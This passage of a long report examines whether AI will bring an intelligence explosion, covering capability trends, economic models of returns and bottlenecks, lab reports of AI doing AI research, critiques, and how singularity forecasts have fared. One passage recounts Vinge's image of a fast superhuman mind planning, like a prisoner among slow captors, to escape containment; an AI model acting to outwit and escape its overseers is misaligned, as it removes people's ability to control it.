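The newest measurements track what AI systems can do rather than what computing costs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system can complete half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 percent. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The longest measured horizon had therefore doubled at least eight times in three years.

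In METR's January results, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Growth may be continually accelerating, but a single speed-up around 2024 could produce the same pattern, because all three periods include the fast growth that followed. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates 4.2 months using METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 percent of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months.

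METR's tests cannot yet show whether the rate has risen again, because they contain too few long tasks. METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The group's September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. This looks like another one-time speedup, followed by two years of steady progress. A point on the index has no natural size, though, so a steady rise in points need not mean a steady increase in what the systems can do.

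Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, published in November 2026, quotes a METR report on a more recent acceleration at Anthropic, which began in late 2025. METR concluded that faster growth in the computing used to train the models had not caused it, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of it. AI that speeds up AI development could make the growth rate keep rising. But METR used Anthropic's private version of the index and unpublished data, so outsiders cannot check the findings. The writer Ramez Naam, whose arguments Smith also summarises, had seen no sign of acceleration in September.

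### Whether cheaper computing speeds up everything else

Even a rapid and lasting acceleration in computing might do little for the economy as a whole. Nordhaus argues that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses use so much more information as it gets cheaper that its share of their costs rises. If it is below 1, that share falls and growth increasingly depends on whatever remains scarce, such as labour, energy or raw materials.

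When substitution in production is easy, Nordhaus's model produces a kind of singularity. Information capital, such as computers and software, takes over nearly all production, including the production of more information capital, while its technology keeps improving. The resulting equation has the same form as Kurzweil's equation when spending grows independently, so output follows a double exponential and its growth rate rises without limit. In one simulation, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and technology improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years.

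Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and impossible to tell apart from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
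| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information's share of all capital is rising | Yes, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive |
| Hidden gains are raising productivity outside information technology | No broad rise | Negative |

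In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. If the trend since 2000 continued in a straight line, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. The other positive test gave a date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

His tests are good evidence that no takeoff was under way by about 2014. The dates are much weaker evidence, because a process that accelerates will not follow a straight line. An economy a few decades from takeoff could show much the same mix of slowly rising shares and ordinary growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that growth in the United States stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024 and exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

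The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), had made a similar argument about demand in *Singularity draft review*. It depends on how much more computing people buy when its price falls. Suppose the price halves ten times. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, people buy 32 times as much computing but spend one thirty-second as much on it. Computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If the elasticity is 2, they buy about a million times as much and spend about a thousand times more, so computing makes up a growing share of the economy. Its share stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin calls steady growth a knife-edge.

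He suggested one reason the elasticity might stay near 1. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement in accuracy multiplies the computing needed. If most problems eventually become like this, exponentially cheaper computing will produce only steady gains.

Even elastic demand would not be enough for a singularity in Nordhaus's sense, because it could raise the economy's growth rate only to that of the information sector. In Quiggin's example of digital communications, that rate was about 70 percent a year, which is extraordinary but not unlimited. Nordhaus found no sign of even this effect. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, although information technology's share rose.

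In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reprinted the 2005 review in October because he thought it already contained the analysis economists were now applying to AI. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asked whether demand for tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres being built. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, in which case most of the money invested in the data centres would be lost. He added that nobody could be sure.

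However, the elasticity of demand for computing can change, because it depends on what computers can do. For most of the period that Quiggin and Nordhaus studied, computers could replace only a small part of human work, so past spending on them is a poor guide to the demand for superintelligent agents. Quiggin himself expects that such agents, if anyone builds them, would grow so fast that they took over the economy.

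## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good held that once a machine could design machines better than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The premise does not guarantee this. The machine's first successor may be only slightly better, and the next improvement may be smaller or take longer. Whether an explosion follows depends on how the size and timing of the gains change from one machine to the next.

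Good also thought that the designers of the first such machine would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he offered a modified version of Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, which are groups of brain cells that work together. The explosion argument does not depend on this theory, because it applies however the first machine comes about.

### Faster minds and better minds

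Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence and explained its speed by comparing it with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can test changes on living bodies. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines that run such tests at much higher speeds to outpace people in a similar way.

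Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster. Vinge thought that even this would be hard to contain, and asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by captors who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years in what would seem to the captors like about five minutes. A strongly superhuman mind thinks better as well as faster, a difference Vinge illustrated with the example of a speeded-up dog. In the 1998 email discussion with Finney and colleagues, he counted uploading as weak superhumanity in its most conservative form. Speeded-up copies of people would look superhuman from outside but "would not become much greater within themselves".

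Hanson doubted that speed alone would do what Vinge expected. He noted that progress had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years even though brains ran at the same speed. Computers had also become far faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking power to matter. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate it and kept improving at the same rate, growth might reach only a doubling every two years.

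Vinge had also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If engineers could not automate the design work that better hardware required, hardware would stop improving. In 1998 he ranked a very fast takeoff first among the possible futures, followed by one in which the singularity never happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

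The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a chain of premises that critics could accept or reject one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

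- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows much more time than most forecasts do. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Relinquishment would be a defeater, so Joy could accept every premise and still call for it.

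Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside Searle's objection about consciousness.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process so that it produces geniuses. Emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the emulation more intelligent either. By contrast, engineers can usually improve software, learning algorithms and artificial evolution. Anyone who rejects the premise has to claim that human intelligence is at or near a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what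 people can build. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this.

The amplification premise is Good's argument, and the case for an intelligence explosion depends most on it. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, and that each later system can create another that is better by at least as much. Enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. This assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

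He suggests three ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or the returns might diminish. If a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, even an infinite series of improvements adds up to only about 21 percent.

The thesis does not have to hold forever, though. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. The argument needs some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. It does not need a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities will also increase if they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the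 ability to be happy.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on his paper. He was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis.

### A model of the returns

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns to intelligence. Let I be the intelligence of the best designers, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the speed

dI/dt = I^r

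This is the feedback equation that Sandberg applied to knowledge, but with intelligence as the variable. The exponent r measures how much a gain in intelligence speeds up the next gain.

| Time t | r = 0.5: (1 + t/2)² | r = 1: e^t | r = 1.5: (1 − t/2)^−2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
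| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

If intelligence initially grows by 10 percent a year, one unit of time is ten years. A hundredfold increase then takes 180 years with r = 0.5, 46 years with r = 1 and 18 years with r = 1.5. Diminishing returns, as with r = 0.5, do not rule out superintelligence, but people would have generations to get used to it, as Hillis told Joy they would.

If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last and takes equally long to build, intelligence grows exponentially (r = 1). The proportionality thesis alone therefore does not produce a mathematical singularity, which would require a further condition, such as designers that also become faster.

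Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If AI designers double their own speed every two years of their own time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Speed grows in proportion to its own square (r = 2), because each improvement is proportional to the designers' current speed and faster designers finish it sooner. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence becomes infinite on the same date. Physical limits would stop the process well before then, but Chalmers thinks the human brain is probably nowhere near them.

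### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have estimated something close to r for ordinary technologies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with the progress it produced. They found that effort was rising and research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms.

The steady doubling of transistor counts under Moore's law looks like the case r = 1, but the semiconductor industry sustained it only by continually adding researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, improvement would have slowed, so r was below 1. If r was 0.5, for example, and output was proportional to the number of researchers, then once chips were a hundred times better, maintaining the same rate of growth would take ten times as many researchers.

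The finding does not refute Good's argument, because his machines would themselves be the extra researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate even as each step takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. For progress to accelerate, then, better AI has to add research capacity faster than the remaining problems become harder.

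Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put this standard into a formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure progress in software by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a system of a given ability. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Existing progress makes further progress easier or harder, as in any industry, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent increase in efficiency. The two elasticities add up to r.

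If r is above 1, growth accelerates even if nobody adds researchers or computers, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. If the elasticity from ordinary research is 0.5, acceleration sustains itself when each doubling of efficiency raises research output by more than about 41 percent through AI's help. In earlier studies of software and AI algorithms, Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) found that ordinary research alone falls short of the threshold.

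### What else research needs

Research also needs things that intelligence cannot immediately supply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. Essential tasks that are hard to improve can prevent this, however productive everything else becomes.

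Suppose that training a system involves two processes that cost the same, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and even making it free cuts the total by only half. A process may also be close to its limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, even a superintelligence can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

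The most obvious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. If AI researchers have far more ideas but no more chips, they will have to delay testing most of them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

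Better algorithms may also need larger computers before they show any benefit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress had been faster at the largest scales of training than at small ones. But researchers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they knew more chips were coming. If chips became scarce, they might look for different ones.

More capable AI can also bring in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips and data to make AI more capable still. This loop could relieve the bottlenecks and produce acceleration even if software alone could not, though building factories and power stations takes longer than changing a program. Construction can also meet political resistance. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

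Even having plenty of researchers might not help much if they get in one another's way. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, listed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research.

An acceleration could also stay within a few fields. AI might become superhuman at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and algorithm research may depend most on such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would meet the condition in Good's argument that machines design better machines, even if no machine surpassed people at everything.

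### An estimate for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether AI research had already reached the threshold, in effect quantifying the proportionality thesis. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which one point is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

They multiplied three quantities, whose product has to exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion. The first is the return to research, which they took to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities, for which they used 6.5. The third is how much research effort rises with each index point, so it has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 percent.

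The actual figure comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's researchers had estimated that a similar recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, productivity would have risen about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

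The comparison depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. The table shows what the same formula gives for other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still tripling every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (early training stage, largest systems) | 18 percent |
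| 3 times (early training stage, used in the estimate) | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 13 percent |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate of progress, 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that figure is probably too high. It relies on the researchers' own impression of a fourfold gain in the work people do, which is only part of what research requires. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4 percent a point, which is too little in every row. Research effort may also have grown faster than the estimate assumes, which would raise the threshold. The calculation gives some evidence, though not strong evidence, against a runaway by the middle of 2026, although its authors think the gain per point is rising.

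### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their own research. Most of these figures are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check the data. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

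In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

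These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes as a result. If Claude's 26 percent is a share of the time that research takes, and the rest takes as long as before, then research would go only about 35 percent faster even if Claude did its part instantly. Producing more code also doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower in early 2025.

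Some of the results also point to uneven abilities. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying it out.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a growing role for AI does not by itself show recursive improvement, which requires the improvements from one cycle to increase the capacity for further improvement. Better evidence would be a series of systems that each produced a larger improvement than the one before with the same resources. METR's later finding that AI caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic comes closer to this, but it rests on unpublished data.

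### Thorstad and Chollet on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. He takes the hypothesis to claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

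Chalmers has a good reply on whether superintelligence will arrive at all. His argument needs only a limited number of improvements, and the model reaches any level of intelligence even with r = 0.5. But this reply does not defend the sudden break in history that Thorstad disputes. Defending that as well requires showing that r is above 1, or close enough to it, over a large range of intelligence. Neither Good's argument nor the available measurements show this.

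Chollet objects that science makes only linear progress even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. This objection would be more damaging if it were right, because progress would slow very sharply with a fixed number of scientists. But it is doubtful that progress has a natural scale on which it is linear. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, for example, while the number of doublings grew linearly. Chalmers notes that his own argument has the same problem, because anyone can rescale a measure of intelligence on which it succeeds into one on which it fails. The best reply to Chollet is therefore to ask about particular abilities that people care about, such as how quickly a system can find a better drug or algorithm. These may grow explosively even if a more abstract measure of scientific progress does not.

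### Cegłowski's objections

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a longer list of objections in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered them one by one in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

Cegłowski pointed out that he could not find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat this until he became the world's greatest neurosurgeon. Brains are too interconnected for that, and artificial minds may be as well. MIRI replied that software differs from brains in this respect. A program that discovers a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart, or build a new system that has it from the beginning. Good's loop requires only that an AI build a better successor, so the AI doesn't have to operate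 on itself.

Cegłowski also argued that AI was succeeding because engineers trained fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that the only way to improve a trained network was to retrain it on more data. MIRI replied that this might be true but that the problem was worth studying anyway. A stronger answer is that algorithmic improvements between 2019 and 2026 cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. Retraining is also no obstacle in principle if AI systems can help do it. But Cegłowski may have been right about data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, so a shortage of good data could still slow the loop.

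He also objects that intelligent creatures need a long childhood. An AI would have to learn from the world and from people, and it couldn't speed up either. MIRI answered that a machine can learn from many experiences at once. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years sees about 100,000, and Britain's National Health Service deals with that many in under four hours. A system trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of some fifty thousand years of a doctor's experience. This is a good answer where the records already exist, but a weaker one for research that needs new experiments, because learning faster from records doesn't shorten a five-year drug trial.

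Cegłowski also worried that the argument treats intelligence as something individuals have, when much of it belongs to a whole civilisation. He said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make chips again. MIRI thought this counted in favour of machines, because they can copy themselves and share every new skill, so one rack of computers could hold several villages of Einsteins. But any number of copies of the stranded designers would still lack a chip factory. Cegłowski's example is therefore best read as an argument about bottlenecks, and its force depends largely on how much an AI could do with existing factories.

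Cegłowski also argued that an intelligent machine might not want to improve itself. His example was a lazy roommate, the cleverest person he had ever met, who spent his days playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI replied that companies have good commercial reasons to build systems that solve practical problems, and none to build one that only plays games. The machine's wishes also matter less than Cegłowski supposed, since a company can give it the task of designing its successor.

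## How the dated forecasts have fared

Several writers who expect a singularity have predicted dates for it, and enough of those dates have passed to check part of their record. Scoring a forecast fairly requires a date, an event that people can recognise when it happens, and a judge other than the forecaster.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote forecasts that meet the first two conditions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list in which he expected each event "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or not in his lifetime, meaning after 2049. However, he marks the results himself. A bet provides a stronger check. The science journalist John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass as human by 2029. Kapor therefore has a good reason to object if Kurzweil scores himself too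 generously.

### Good and Vinge

In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this is only weak evidence against Good's judgement. If he put the chance at 51 percent, he gave a 49 percent chance to what happened. A sceptic who put the chance of such a machine at 10 percent would have given that outcome 90 percent, so the result favours the sceptic by less than two to one.

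In March 1993, Vinge first predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by March 2023. He then gave a range of 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge was right that it would not arrive before 2005, which was the easier part of the forecast, but whether it will arrive by 2030 is still open. People may disagree about the result even in 2031, because Vinge named no test or judge and a machine can beat everyone at some tasks while failing at others.

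He also wrote that if improvement in hardware began to level off in the early 2000s, it would be a sign that the singularity was not coming. Nordhaus's figures show the cost of computing still falling fast up to 2014, so this sign did not appear on time.

Vinge based his dates on hardware, and reported wide disagreement about how much a mind needs. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority thought single neurons might be so powerful that computers fell short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, machines would match the brain in about 2007 by the first estimate and about 2042 by the second, so a ten-million-fold disagreement moves the date by only 35 years. These dates are for hardware alone, and Vinge expected the software to take longer.

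### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

Kurzweil has kept the same dates for decades. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he stood by 2045 for the singularity and 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He said a machine would probably pass sooner. According to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. He also expects that by the early 2030s medicine will add at least a year to life expectancy every year. Statisticians already measure life expectancy, so that forecast is easy to check, but no existing scale could measure a millionfold gain in intelligence.

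Until those dates arrive, the best evidence comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. He assessed the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised volunteers to assess both sets and published their results for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

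| Who marked | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 102 (94%) | 3 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 127 (86%) | 17 (12%) | 3 (2%) |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Volunteers on the Youtopia website | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

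The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their judgements, 531 for the group of nine and 3,078 for the 2019 predictions. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years on the 2009 predictions and did not mark him down for obvious ones, but he told the volunteers not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt.

Much of the gap between the marks Kurzweil gave his forecasts and the marks others gave them comes from words like "common". Kurzweil predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also predicted that people would commonly use three-dimensional chips. Rennie cites a forecast in a 2008 market survey that such chips would have only about 6 percent of the market outside memory even by 2015.

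The results also depend on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so a failed prediction about roads was scored as half right. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in chips, so the 172 statements provide far fewer than 172 independent tests.

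The volunteers were also imperfect judges, since they came from internet forums and some may not have known about the newest products. The two groups had nearly the same instructions, but their results differed by 12 percentage points, perhaps partly because the Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to judge. Even so, Kurzweil's own figure of 86 percent is far above both results. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own accuracy.

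It is hard to judge how impressive 42 percent is, because nobody has a comparable list of what other informed people would have predicted in 1999. Rennie argues that some of Kurzweil's successes were less original than they seem. In 1990 Kurzweil foresaw a society that used networked computers for everyday tasks, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

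The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent of judgements rated a prediction true, 12 percent weakly true and 52 percent plainly false. Five predictions were rated false by every volunteer who assessed them, and all five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller seems to be in the room. One of the highest scores went to a prediction that privacy would remain a major political issue, with a database storing nearly everything a person does. Two other predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic, which had nothing to do with the theory behind them.

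Some readers of these results suspect that Kurzweil predicts the right events but expects them too early. If he is always ten years early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from the publication of the book that gave each date, they would arrive in 2059 and 2085. However, his failed predictions about virtual reality are weak evidence about AI. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Some of his software predictions, such as live captions and translation, came true only shortly before 2020, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have foreseen them in 1999 by extending the trends of the time.

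### Joy's three dates

Joy made three forecasts in April 2000 that people can now check at least in part. One was that the "enabling breakthrough" to assemblers, Drexler's proposed machines for building things molecule by molecule, was "quite likely" within twenty years. Nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by 2020. But Joy predicted only the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible and didn't say what it would be, so a defender could claim it has already happened.

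His forecast for molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, was clearer but wrong. He expected the field to mature quickly and become "enormously lucrative" within the decade. Chipmakers were still using silicon in 2010 and still do today.

This failure matters because Joy based his third forecast, a millionfold gain in computing power between 2000 and 2030, on molecular electronics. That gain requires power to double about every 18 months. At that rate, machines would be about 160,000 times as powerful in 2026 as in 2000.

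Whether Joy's forecast is on track depends on the numerical precision of the calculations being compared. One of the fastest PC processors of 2000, Intel's one-gigahertz Pentium III, could do at most four 32-bit calculations per cycle, or four billion a second. The table compares this with the peak speeds Nvidia gives for its B200, a processor for AI data centres announced in 2024.

| Precision of the B200's calculations | Calculations per second | Multiple of the Pentium III at 32 bits |
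|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 75 trillion | 19,000 |
| 16-bit | 2,250 trillion | 560,000 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 trillion | 1.1 million |
| 4-bit | 9,000 trillion | 2.3 million |

Joy's forecast is far behind schedule at 32 bits, the precision of the old chip, although it came true early at 8 bits. The lower rows favor the new chip, because a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values and is much easier to calculate with. But neural networks work well with such rough numbers, and Joy wanted to know when machines would be powerful enough for intelligence, so the lower rows are more relevant to his question. The top row is a better guide for simulating molecules, which often needs high precision. The B200 also costs many times as much as a home computer did in 2000, but Joy's forecast did not mention price.

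Joy was roughly right about computing power for AI, even though it did not come from the technology he expected. He also thought this power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. That forecast is still open, and also depends on software.

### Why the surveys differ by decades

Surveys replace one person's guess with the median of many. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the October 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a later round from December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

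The table compares the results with those of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's figures come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The last two rows come from a July 2026 list of questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts.

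| Who answered, and when | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
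| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The largest gap is between the answers to two questions in the same survey. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in 2024 the median forecast for full automation was 56 years later. The researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain this. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs and everything that could go wrong in them. Because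 the answers depend so much on the wording, 2042 is not a precise estimate.

Definitions explain much of the remaining difference between forecasts. Metaculus users are forecasting when one system will pass a short list of tests, which for the easier question include a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A system could pass them all and still be unable to do most jobs.

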